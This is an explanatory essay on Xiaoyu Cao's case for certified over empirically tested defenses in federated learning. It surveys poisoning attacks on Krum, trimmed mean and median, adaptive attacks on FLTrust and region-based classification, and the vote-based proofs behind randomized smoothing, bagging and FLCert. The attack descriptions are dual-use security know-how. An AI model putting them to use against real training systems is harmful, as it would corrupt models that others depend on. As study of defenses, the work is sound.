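# Xiaoyu Cao's case for provable over empirical robustness guarantees

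## Cao's argument and the terms it uses

Xiaoyu Cao is a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning, studying how an attacker can make a trained model give wrong answers and which defenses can prevent it. Much of this work concerns federated learning, in which many clients (phones, sensors, companies) help train one shared model by computing updates on data they keep. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. The server that runs the training never sees the clients' data. That helps privacy, but it also makes it hard for the server to tell honest clients from malicious ones (those an attacker has hijacked or faked).

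Cao makes the argument most plainly in the doctoral dissertation *Secure Federated Learning* (2022). Cao first constructs attacks that break the existing defenses, then presents a new defense, FLTrust, which withstood every attack tried on it, including one designed to beat it. Cao describes attackers and defenders as being in an arms race, however, and concedes that good test results for FLTrust "cannot guarantee its security against future attacks". A defense with a mathematical proof is, in Cao's words, "one way to end the arms race". The last part of the dissertation presents such a defense, FLCert, whose guarantee holds whatever the attacker does, provided the number of malicious clients stays below a threshold.

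Cao was a doctoral student of Neil Gong at Iowa State University, according to Gong's home page there, *Neil Zhenqiang Gong*. Gong later joined the faculty at Duke, according to the Duke Pratt School of Engineering's page *Neil Gong*, and Cao received a doctorate from Duke in 2022. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the dissertation's last part, already gives Cao's affiliation as Meta. DBLP's page *Xiaoyu Cao* mixes several people of that name, but the papers written with Gong are easy to identify. They run from 2017, when the two published a defense called region-based classification, to 2023. Cao is first author of the certified defenses for federated learning, while Jinyuan Jia or Binghui Wang is first author of most of the others.

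The last security paper on that list, *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), also contains Cao's latest position on the question. *FedRecover* states that existing defenses, including those with proofs, remain vulnerable when the attacker controls a large number of clients. It therefore recommends defense in depth, which means preventing what attacks one can, detecting the malicious clients that get through, and then repairing the model. The paper contributes a method for the repair. The server keeps a record of past models and client updates, removes the clients it has detected, and retrains while estimating most of the remaining clients' updates from the record. In one test, after a 40-client attack had succeeded completely, the repaired model was as good as one retrained from scratch, and the clients did 88% less work on average. *FedRecover* and *FLCert* both came out as preprints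 in October 2022, so this position is probably better read as a statement of what proofs don't cover than as a change of mind.

### Evasion, poisoning and the federated training loop

In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small change to an input at test time, such as adding a faint pattern to a photograph, so that the trained model misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the training updates so that the resulting model makes errors. Cao has worked on both, but the dissertation is about poisoning.

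In an untargeted poisoning attack, the attacker wants the model to be wrong as often as possible, while in a targeted attack the model should behave normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. Cao and colleagues give the example of malicious clients that relabel cars with certain stripes as birds, so that the shared model later classifies striped cars as birds. A malicious client can falsify its local data and then train on it normally, or it can skip the training and send the server a made-up update. Sending a made-up update is at least as powerful, since the client can always send the update that falsified data would have produced.

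Federated learning proceeds in rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current global model, a long list of numbers w, to all the clients or to a selection of them.
2. Each client i starts from w and trains on its own data, which gives it a local model wᵢ. It sends back the difference, gᵢ = wᵢ − w.
3. The server combines these differences into a single update g by some aggregation rule, and replaces w with w + ηg, where η sets the size of the step.

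The standard rule, Google's FedAvg, sets g to the average of the gᵢ, weighted by how much data each client holds. Under the usual threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, controls and may change), the attacker controls some of the clients but not the server, and those clients may send any update. In the strongest version, the attacker also knows the aggregation rule and every honest client's data and updates.

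Under that threat model, a plain average fails. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can make any weighted average equal any vector U it chooses. If the server computes the sum of λᵢgᵢ over n clients, the malicious client n works out what the others contribute, subtracts that from U, divides by its own weight λₙ and sends the result. For example, suppose ten clients have equal weight and the nine honest ones send +1 for some parameter. An attacker who wants the average to be −5 sends −59.

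An update can do harm without an extreme value such as −59, which a server could discard on sight. In an experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) split a standard set of handwritten digits among 40 machines and had two of them (5%) train on labels in which every digit d became 9 − d. These two sent updates of ordinary size, but the accuracy of a simple classifier trained by plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

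### Three kinds of robustness claim

Researchers in this field call a defense "robust" or "secure" on three different grounds, and most of Cao's argument depends on distinguishing them.

The most common ground for calling a defense robust is that it survived the attacks its designers tried. For example, *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports a test error of 0.04 on handwritten digits under every attack in its evaluation. The error was also 0.04 when 60% of the clients were malicious and mounted an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. This is stronger evidence than many defenses have, but it covers only a finite list of attacks, and a better search might find a stronger adaptive attack.

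A parameter bound is a theorem about the numbers inside the trained model. Such bounds are associated with Byzantine-robust aggregators, a family of aggregation rules that replace the plain average with something less sensitive to outliers. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way. Krum picks the client update closest to its nearest neighbors. The median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the few largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. In the digit experiment above, the median brought accuracy back to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%.

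The theorems behind these rules need assumptions about the data. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and do not scatter too widely. If n clients include m malicious ones and 2m + 2 < n, Krum's choice then points, on average, in roughly the direction that honest training would take. Yin and colleagues assume that each of n clients holds s examples drawn independently from a common distribution, and that a fraction α of the clients is malicious. Suppose also that the loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce, is strongly convex: shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and a guaranteed minimum curvature. With the trimmed mean, the trained parameters then end up within a distance of the order of

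α/√s + 1/√(sn)

of the best possible ones, leaving aside logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of parameters. The median adds a term of order 1/s. They also showed that no algorithm can beat the order of this bound for strongly convex losses. By this measure, then, the attacker always retains some influence, in proportion to α.

The theorem is weaker for neural networks, whose losses are not bowl-shaped. It bounds only the slope of the loss at some point during training, so training passes close to a flat spot, but the theorem does not show where that spot is or that it is near the one honest training would have found. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, describe Byzantine-robust methods as bounding the difference between the parameters learned with and without malicious clients. That overstates the guarantee for neural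 networks, the models people mostly train.

What Cao means by "provable" is a label guarantee. Write h(C, x) for the label that a model trained on the set of clients C gives to a test input x, and let C′ be the same set after some of its members have turned malicious. Cao and colleagues call the method provably secure for x if

h(C′, x) = h(C, x) for every C′ with at most m* malicious clients.

The number m* is the certified security level, and it differs from one input to the next. The words "for every" include attacks that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so it can also hold for a wrong label. The papers therefore report certified accuracy at m, which is the share of test inputs that the method classifies correctly and whose certified security level is at least m. FedAvg with a single global model has a certified accuracy of zero as soon as one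 client is malicious. FLCert does better by training many models on different groups of clients and letting them vote.

A bound on how far an attacker can move a model's parameters does not by itself guarantee that the model's labels stay the same. Suppose a classifier has two parameters, w = (1.00, −0.98), and answers "yes" when the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. For the input (1, 1), the score is 0.02, so the answer is "yes". If an attacker moves the second parameter by only 0.03, to −1.01, the score becomes −0.01 and the answer changes to "no". The input (1, 0) keeps its score of 1.00 under the same move, so its answer does not change. Determining which inputs a bound protects therefore requires knowing its actual size and how sensitive each input's score is to changes in the parameters. The published bounds leave constants unspecified, and a deep network has millions of parameters through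 which a small move can affect the score.

The implication also fails in the other direction. When many models vote, an attacker can change the parameters of a few of them by any amount without changing the winning label.

Gong, in a set of lecture slides also titled *Secure Federated Learning*, objects that the parameter bounds rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice and that they do not limit the test error. The first objection is plausible, since two people rarely type the same things on their phones. Gong lists a limit on the number of malicious clients as the provable method's "only assumption", although the proof also assumes a server that runs the training as specified. Gong also notes that FLTrust has a theorem, which under certain assumptions bounds the distance between its model and the best one for any number of malicious clients. Cao's dissertation nonetheless treats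 FLTrust as an empirical defense. This is consistent with what Cao means by provable, but it means that a defense called "empirical" in these papers may still have a theorem.

### The argument as premises

"One way to end the arms race" is a modest claim. Moving from it to the view that security should rest on proofs rather than tests requires four premises, and the dissertation's summary explicitly argues for only the first two.

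1. Empirical defenses keep failing. This is a generalization from a track record, so what matters is how many defenses broke, how badly, and whether those tested against adaptive attacks lasted longer. FLTrust is an awkward case for it. Cao's complaint in the dissertation is that FLTrust might fall to some future attack, and Cao does not report one that beats it.

2. A proof covers attacks that nobody has seen. Within the threat model this is true almost by definition, if the proof is correct. Trouble can come from a system that departs from the procedure in the theorem, or from an attacker who does something the threat model leaves out.

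3. The assumptions of the proof are realistic. For a label guarantee the main one is that malicious clients number no more than m*. The server has no direct way to count them, and Cao and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker could simulate many fake smartphones on one powerful computer. Cao and colleagues, in the FedRecover paper, treat a large number of malicious clients as something to plan for. This looks like the premise most exposed to doubt, and some of the doubt comes from Cao's own papers.

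4. The price is bearable. A certified defense may cost accuracy when nobody is attacking, and it may cost computation in training or in use. The authors of FLCert argue that clients need do no extra work, but each of the voting models learns from only a fraction of the clients. The limiting case is one that Yin and colleagues describe: a server that outputs zero whatever its clients send. No attacker can affect it, and it learns nothing.

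## Attack experiments: how the empirical defenses failed

The premise that empirical defenses keep failing rests on a few cases. Cao was involved in them both as a designer of defenses and as a co-author of attacks.

### Region-based classification

Cao's first defense was against evasion attacks. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017), Cao and Gong began by slightly altering an image of a handwritten 0 so that a neural network read it as each of the other nine digits. They used the strongest attacks then available, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. They then drew 10,000 random points from a small cube around each altered image and had the network label them. For most of the altered images, the network labeled the majority of these points 0. Carlini and Wagner's attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past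 the boundary between two labels, and a random step from there usually leads back to the original label.

To classify an image x, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the defense therefore draws 1,000 random points from the cube of images in which no pixel differs from x by more than r. It labels each point with the ordinary network and returns the most common label. A larger r makes the vote harder to fool but eventually makes it less accurate on clean images. Cao and Gong set aside 5,000 clean images and raised r in steps of 0.01 for as long as the vote was at least as accurate on them as the ordinary network. This gave r = 0.3 for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and r = 0.02 for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

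Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. The success rate of one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks fell from 100% against the plain network to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

Cao and Gong also tested an attacker who knows about the vote. If the ordinary attack adds noise δ to an image, their adaptive version adds (1 + α)δ, which pushes the image further past the boundary in the same direction. On MNIST, this worked best with the noise doubled (α = 1), producing the attacker's chosen label 64% of the time. Adding more noise lowered the success rate because it pushed images into the region of a third label. On CIFAR-10, the best success rate was 85%, at 2.8 times the original noise.

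The 64% limit applies only to attacks that scale up existing noise. Carlini and Wagner's attack can be set to look for wrong answers with higher confidence. At a higher setting, it succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST, using 70% more noise on average than the plain network required. An attacker who accepted any wrong label and tried several settings on each image also reached 100%, with only about 17% more noise. Cao and Gong pointed out that some of the noisier images no longer looked like the original digit to a person. They had also said that their goal was to make attacks harder rather than to eliminate them, but 17% more noise is a small increase.

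He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, then built an attack called OPTMARGIN that optimizes against the vote itself. Standard attacks follow the slope of a classifier's output, and a majority vote has no usable slope, which is why Cao and Gong had aimed their attacks at the plain network. He and colleagues replaced the vote with a stand-in that does have one. It consists of 20 copies of the network, 19 of which receive the image shifted by a fixed random amount, while the last receives it unshifted. The attack minimizes

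(size of the noise)² + c × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₂₀),

where ℓᵢ is positive while copy i still gives the right label and zero once it gives a wrong one, and c sets the trade-off. The resulting image has wrong labels around it in most directions, so its random neighbors vote the wrong way.

On 100 test images from each dataset, OPTMARGIN cut the accuracy of region-based classification to 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% and 71% under the ordinary attack. Its average distortion was 2.2 times that of the ordinary attack on MNIST (a root-mean-square change of 0.158 per pixel, against 0.073) and 1.4 times on CIFAR-10 (1.13 against 0.82, on a scale of 0 to 255). He et al. note that the noise on the digits is visible but that a person can still read them easily.

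The comparison with the 64% is not quite like for like. OPTMARGIN counts any wrong label as a success, which is easier than producing a chosen one, and He and colleagues used 100 points in the vote where Cao and Gong had used 1,000. The number of points probably matters little, since more of them only measure the same region more exactly. The main weakness of the first adaptive test was that it searched along a single line through a space of 784 dimensions, and the direction of that line came from an attack on a different classifier. (The vote itself had a better future, as the forerunner of the certified method called randomized smoothing.)

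### The attack on Krum, trimmed mean and median

Cao's work on federated learning began with attacks. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), to which Fang and Cao contributed equally, attacked the aggregation rules whose theorems bound malicious clients' effect on the model's parameters. In each round, the attacker works out which way each parameter would move if every client were honest, then chooses malicious updates that push the combined result as far as possible the other way. The attacker maximizes s · (w − w′), where s lists the honest directions (+1 or −1 for each parameter), w is the model that honest clients would produce, and w′ is the model under attack.

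The attack depends on the aggregation rule. Krum selects the update closest to its nearest neighbors, so the malicious clients send nearly identical updates. The attacker starts with a large step in the wrong direction and keeps halving it until Krum selects a malicious update.

Fang and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The server knew how many were malicious and dropped the 20 largest and 20 smallest values of each parameter. Suppose a parameter should go down. The malicious clients all send values above the largest honest one. The server drops those 20 values, but it also drops the 20 lowest honest ones, so it averages the top 60 of the 80 honest values. The average is too high even though it includes no malicious values. The same attack moves the median from the middle of the honest values to a point about 63% of the way up. Each shift is small,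 but the shifts keep opposing the honest direction over the 2,000 rounds of neural network training.

These are the error rates that Fang and colleagues measured for a neural network on MNIST:

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Flipped labels | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| New attack, partial knowledge | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
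| New attack, full knowledge | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

With partial knowledge, the attacker knows only the data of the 20 malicious clients and has to guess the honest directions from it. In one test the guess was right for 76% of the parameters. Krum and the trimmed mean would have seemed robust if they had been tested only against random noise and flipped labels. The damage was worse on some other datasets. On images of tissue from cancer patients, the error of the trimmed mean rose from 0.17 to 0.69.

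The theorems behind these rules are still true, since their unspecified constants allow a large error in practice. Fang and colleagues also attacked logistic regression, a simple classifier for which they say the guarantees do hold, and raised the error of the trimmed mean from 0.12 to 0.52. This does not cleanly test the theorem, because Yin and colleagues assumed that all clients draw their data from one distribution, whereas the clients here had disproportionately many examples of particular digits. Such differences spread out the honest clients' values, which gives the attacker more room. In FLTrust experiments with digits spread evenly across clients, the same kind of attack raised the error of the trimmed mean and the median only from 0.06 to 0.13, although it raised Krum's from 0.10 to 0.90.

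Fang and colleagues tried to repair the rules by giving the server 100 clean examples, so that it could check each client's update and discard the most harmful ones. In tests with logistic regression, one version of the check brought the trimmed mean's error from 0.23 back to 0.12, its level without an attack. For Krum, the most effective version only reduced the error from 0.72 to 0.48.

### FLTrust

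FLTrust also gives the server about 100 clean examples, but uses them differently. Cao and colleagues argue that the earlier rules fail because the server has no client it can trust as a point of reference. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own examples in each round, just as a client would, and obtains an update g₀. It then treats each client's update gᵢ as follows:

1. It computes a trust score, TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)). The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions.
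2. It rescales gᵢ to the same length as g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

A client whose update points against the server's therefore has no influence, and a client gains nothing by sending a huge update. The server still needs the clients, because training on its own 100 examples alone gave an error of 0.21 on digits.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% malicious clients. The table shows the highest error that any of four untargeted attacks produced, alongside the error of plain averaging without an attack.

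| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spread evenly | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Digits, spread unevenly | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Clothing images | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Phone motion sensors | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
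| Tissue images | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

One of the four attacks was adaptive. Cao and colleagues inserted FLTrust's rule into the optimization problem from the earlier attack paper and gave the attacker full knowledge, including the server's update. This was a much better test than the one Cao had run on region-based classification, because the attacker optimized against the actual defense. The attack was also strong enough to raise the error to 0.94 on a variant of FLTrust that included the server's update in the average.

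In this search, however, the attacker planned only one round at a time and estimated the slope by trying random changes, 100 for each malicious client, in a network with more than 100,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues considered this enough for the search to converge, but a later attack, PoisonedFL, defeated FLTrust.

FLTrust also depends on the quality of the server's examples. On the unevenly spread digits, its error under the adaptive attack was 0.08 when 40% of those examples came from a single class, and 0.90 when 80% did. Although Cao argued for provable guarantees, he later co-wrote more empirical defenses, FLDetector and FedRecover.

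### Whether the attacks assume too many malicious clients

In the main federated experiments above, the attacker controls a fifth of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues object in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that no realistic attacker controls so many. Two of the four authors work at Google. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic share at no more than 0.1% for an attacker who only tampers with the data on phones, and no more than 0.01% for one who breaks into the phones and rewrites their updates.

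At those levels, robust aggregation rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on all three datasets, even under new attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues had designed to be stronger than existing ones. This held for the trimmed mean, a variant of Krum that averages several updates, and a rule that needs much less computation and only caps the length of each update. The losses were small because a server training across phones contacts only a few of them in each round. If it samples 50 clients and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, a malicious one takes part in about one round in 200. If 20% are malicious, about ten take part in each round.

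Shejwalkar and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Cao. The cap on length has no established robustness theorem, yet it did as well as the rules that have one, and in one test with 10% malicious clients it did better than the trimmed mean. They conclude that judging these rules requires thorough experiments, regardless of their theoretical guarantees.

Their most surprising claim, that even plain averaging is robust in practice, is weaker than it sounds because they score an attack by the best accuracy the model reaches in any round. A model that trains well and then collapses therefore counts as nearly unharmed. They acknowledge that a single malicious update can ruin the model once the server averages it in, which is consistent with what Blanchard and colleagues proved.

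The reply to the objection is that an attacker doesn't need to hijack phones, because fake clients are easy to create. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks become effective once more than 10% to 15% of clients are malicious, and they argue that an attacker could reach this share by adding fake devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead assume that deployed systems keep fake accounts out. They write that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its account checks before it deploys federated learning.

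Their own estimate of about $25 for a phone suggests that the answer depends on the size of the system. To make up 20% of the clients in a system with a billion honest ones, an attacker would have to add 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion. In a system with 10,000 honest clients, the attacker would need only 2,500 phones, which would cost about $60,000. Software that imitates phones would be cheaper still if the provider cannot detect it. The objection therefore looks strong for Gboard and much weaker for a small service without good device checks. But cheap fakes are also a problem for Cao, because they could exceed the limit on malicious clients in a certified defense too.

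### What the record says about the next defense

Testing has improved less than one might expect. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that researchers typically evaluate defenses in isolation and against a limited set of attacks. In response, they built FLPoison, a shared benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defenses.

According to Zhang and colleagues, rules such as Krum and the median can handle the early attacks, which sent random noise or reversed updates. Many later attacks keep malicious updates within the normal variation among honest clients' updates, which leaves little for an outlier filter to detect. One of them, MinMax, distorts an update as much as possible while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

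Another attack, inner product manipulation, exploits a gap in the theorems. Many robust rules guarantee that the combined update lies within some distance of the honest one. Late in training, the honest update can be shorter than that distance, so the combined update can point in the opposite direction and still satisfy the guarantee. Researchers outside Cao's group developed this attack at about the same time as Fang and colleagues developed theirs, so the case against these rules does not depend on one group's experiments.

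These failures are a reason to be less confident in a new defense, but the record probably overstates how often defenses fail, because unsuccessful attacks usually aren't published. The failures also differ in severity. Region-based classification was left with almost no accuracy, while a model trained with median aggregation still classified about two thirds of the digits correctly when a fifth of the clients were attacking.

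The quality of the original test seems to matter as well. Region-based classification, whose adaptive test never optimized against the vote, was broken within about a year. FLTrust, which was tested against an attack built for its own rule, seems to have lasted longer. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that empirical defenses vary widely in quality and that a serious adaptive test gives some evidence of robustness.

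These papers suggest that surviving its designers' attacks is weak evidence that a defense will survive other people's. That is a good reason to want a proof, and specifically a proof about labels, since Krum, the trimmed mean and the median already had theorems about parameters when Fang and colleagues attacked them. The papers don't show that every defense without a proof can be broken, and a new one might be secure even though nobody can prove it.

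## Proofs: what the certified methods guarantee

The certified defenses that Cao helped develop classify an input by majority vote, and their proofs share one argument. Suppose 100 voters label a photograph, 70 vote "cat" and 30 vote "dog", and an attacker can control at most s of them. At worst, the attacker moves s votes from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead of 40 by 2s. If the attacker controls 19 voters, "cat" still wins by 51 to 49, no matter how the attacker gained control of them. Each proof then only has to establish a limit on the number of votes an attack can change.

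In randomized smoothing, the votes are one classifier's answers to many noisy copies of the input, and the limit depends on how much the attacker changes the input. In bagging, the voters are models trained on random samples of the training data, and the limit depends on the number of poisoned examples. In Cao's two federated methods, the voters are models trained by different groups of clients, and the limit depends on the number of malicious clients.

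### Smoothing: limiting the effect of a changed input

Region-based classification had no proven limit on how many votes an attack could change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a limit for a similar vote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They add Gaussian noise, shifting each pixel value by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, instead of drawing random points from a cube.

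The shape of the noise matters because an attacker who adds δ to an image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The classifier gives the same answers where the old and new clouds overlap, so only votes outside the overlap can change. For MNIST digits, Cao and Gong used a cube with r = 0.3. If the attacker changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.01, the old and new cubes share only about two millionths of their volume. Two Gaussian clouds with the same spread per pixel would still overlap by about 42%. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gave general methods for deriving a guarantee from any noise distribution, not only Gaussian noise.

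The theorem of Cohen and colleagues needs two numbers from the vote: the winning label's share of the noisy copies, p_A, and the runner-up's share, p_B. The winner stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change of that size could alter one pixel value by 163, or 100 values by 16 each.

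The proof is based on the classifier that would lose the most votes. Suppose there are only two labels and "cat" has a share p_A of 90%. The worst classifier with that share has a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the attacker's change. Its share for "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and Φ converts a point on the bell curve into a share. With σ = 0.5, the share is 78% for a change of 0.25, 61% for a change of 0.5 and 50% for a change of 0.64, where the lead disappears. Every other classifier with the same starting share keeps at least as many votes, so the theorem holds for any classifier.

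This made the method usable with large networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. No other type of certified defense had worked on ImageNet at the time. Since nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, they estimated it cautiously from the network's labels for 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

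Many systems, such as web search and recommenders, return several answers. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out when a label is sure to stay among the k labels with the most votes. An attacker who wants to remove it has to lift k rivals above it at the same time, and those rivals draw on the same pool of votes. The certified radius is the R that solves

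Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over t of Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_t) + R/σ) / t,

where p is the label's own share, t runs from 1 to k, and q_t is the combined share of the t weakest of its k strongest rivals. The left side is the smallest share the label can end up with. On the right, the numerator is the most that the t rivals can reach together, so the weakest of them gets at most 1/t of it. For k = 1 the solution is Cohen's radius.

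Suppose the correct label has 40% of the vote, one rival has 45% and the next has 10%, again with σ = 0.5. The correct label loses the ordinary vote but is still in the top two. To push it out, the attacker must also lift the 10% label above it, which requires a change of at least about 0.26.

At radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5, Jia and colleagues certified 46.6% of ImageNet test images for the top label, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five, using networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained. On CIFAR-10, the top-label figure was 45.2%.

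The proof would have stopped many of the attacks that broke region-based classification on CIFAR-10. Their noise averaged about 0.25 by the same measure of size, and no attack of that size can succeed on the 45.2% of images certified at 0.5, even if it optimizes against the vote. On MNIST, the same attack's noise averaged about 4.4, far beyond the radii discussed here, so the proof would probably have stopped none of the typical attacks on that dataset.

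### Bagging: limiting the effect of poisoned examples

Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating) is an old way to make models more accurate. It trains a model on each of many random samples of the training data and combines their predictions by vote. Battista Biggio and colleagues proposed it as a defense against poisoning in 2011, but like smoothing, it was at first only an empirical defense. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved a robustness guarantee for it in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

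Suppose there are n training examples and each model trains on k of them, drawn at random with replacement. If the attacker changes r examples, the probability that a model trains on none of them is (1 − r/n)ᵏ. For MNIST, with n = 60,000, k = 100 and r = 100, that is about 84.6%, so the attacker can affect about 15.4% of the models. The winning label is safe if it leads by more than twice that share, or about 31 percentage points.

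The required lead is smaller for an attacker who can only add or delete examples. Leaving aside small rounding terms, the conditions are:

| What the attacker does to r examples | Lead must exceed | With the MNIST numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes them | 2 − 2(1 − r/n)ᵏ | 31 points |
| Adds them | (1 + r/n)ᵏ − 1 | 18 points |
| Deletes them | 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ | 15 points |

Deletion is the weakest attack because the attacker can take votes away from the winner but cannot train any model on false data.

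In 2020, Jia and colleagues used 1,000 models to reach a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST when an attacker may change, add or delete any 100 training examples. On the easier task of telling the digit 1 from 7, their certified accuracy was 96.95% with 50 poisoned examples. Three earlier certified defenses, including one Cao co-wrote, had a certified accuracy of zero on that test.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, independently found a simpler version at about the same time. They split the training examples into separate parts and train one model on each, so adding or deleting an example can affect only one model's vote. The guarantee involves no random sampling, so it has no chance of error. For at least half of the MNIST test images, it held against more than 500 added or deleted training images. The corresponding number for CIFAR-10 was nine. A changed image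 counts as two, a deletion and an addition. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the argument to networks of linked data.

### Federated learning: limiting the effect of malicious clients

A guarantee that holds only up to a set number of poisoned examples gives little protection in federated learning. One malicious client can falsify all of its data and add unlimited fake examples, so it can exceed a limit of 100 by itself. Cao and colleagues therefore proved a guarantee that holds up to a set number of malicious clients, however many examples each one poisons.

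A certificate's usefulness can depend more on what it measures than on how good its proof is. CRFL, a certified defense by Chulin Xie and colleagues, covers a particular backdoor attack (one that makes the model misclassify inputs carrying a chosen pattern) and assumes a limit on how much malicious clients change their data. Cao and colleagues point out that a client can change its data without limit, so they give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious.

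In ensemble federated learning, the 2021 method, the server draws many random groups of k clients and trains a separate global model with each group. Any existing federated algorithm will do, including plain averaging. The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls the model of any group containing a malicious client. With n clients, m of them malicious, the winning label y keeps its place over the runner-up z if

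p_y − p_z > 2 − 2 · C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where p_y and p_z are the two labels' shares of the vote and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. The fraction is the share of groups with no malicious client. For 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of 10, about 18% of groups contain a malicious client, so y needs a lead of about 37 points.

The shares p_y and p_z are shares of the votes from all possible groups of clients. With 30 clients and groups of two, there are 435 groups, so the server can train a model on each. With 100 clients and groups of ten, there are 17 trillion, so Cao and colleagues train on a random selection, usually 500, and use a cautious lower estimate of the winner's share. They assign all the remaining votes to the runner-up, so the method abstains unless that estimate is above half. The chance that even one certificate in the whole test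 set is wrong is at most 0.1%. In 2021, the method certified 88% of MNIST test digits with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious, when the data was spread evenly.

FLCert (2022) keeps the random groups as one variant and adds another in which every client belongs to exactly one group. The server assigns clients by hashing their user IDs with a fixed function that scatters them over the groups. Clients cannot change their IDs after registration, so an attacker cannot move a client to a more useful group. The server also fixes the random seeds in training, so a group without malicious clients produces the same model whether or not other groups are attacked.

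The proof of the bound for separate groups is only a few lines long. Suppose that, without an attack, n_y group models vote for y and n_z vote for the runner-up z.

1. Each malicious client belongs to one group, so m malicious clients affect at most m votes.
2. At worst, all of those votes move from y to z. Then y has at least n_y − m votes and z has at most n_z + m.
3. The label y still wins if n_y − m > n_z + m. If the two are equal, FLCert chooses the label with the smaller number, so y also survives a tie if y < z.

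Solving for m gives the certified security level,

m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − 1[z < y]) / 2⌋,

where 1[z < y] is 1 if the tie-break favors z and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi had published the same formula for training examples.

For example, suppose 500 groups give 360 votes to y, 100 to z and 40 to other labels. If the tie-break favors y, then m* = 260/2 = 130. If 130 malicious clients each switch a different group's vote from y to z, the result is 230 to 230, and y wins the tie. If the tie-break favors z, m* is 259/2 rounded down, or 129. With 129 votes switched, y still leads 231 to 229, but one more malicious client could change the label.

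In 2022, Cao and colleagues reported that FLCert with 500 separate groups had a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST when 100 of 1,000 clients were malicious. This means the correct label led by at least 200 of the 500 votes for 81% of the test digits. The digits were spread evenly across clients, and certified accuracy was at most 74% when they were spread unevenly.

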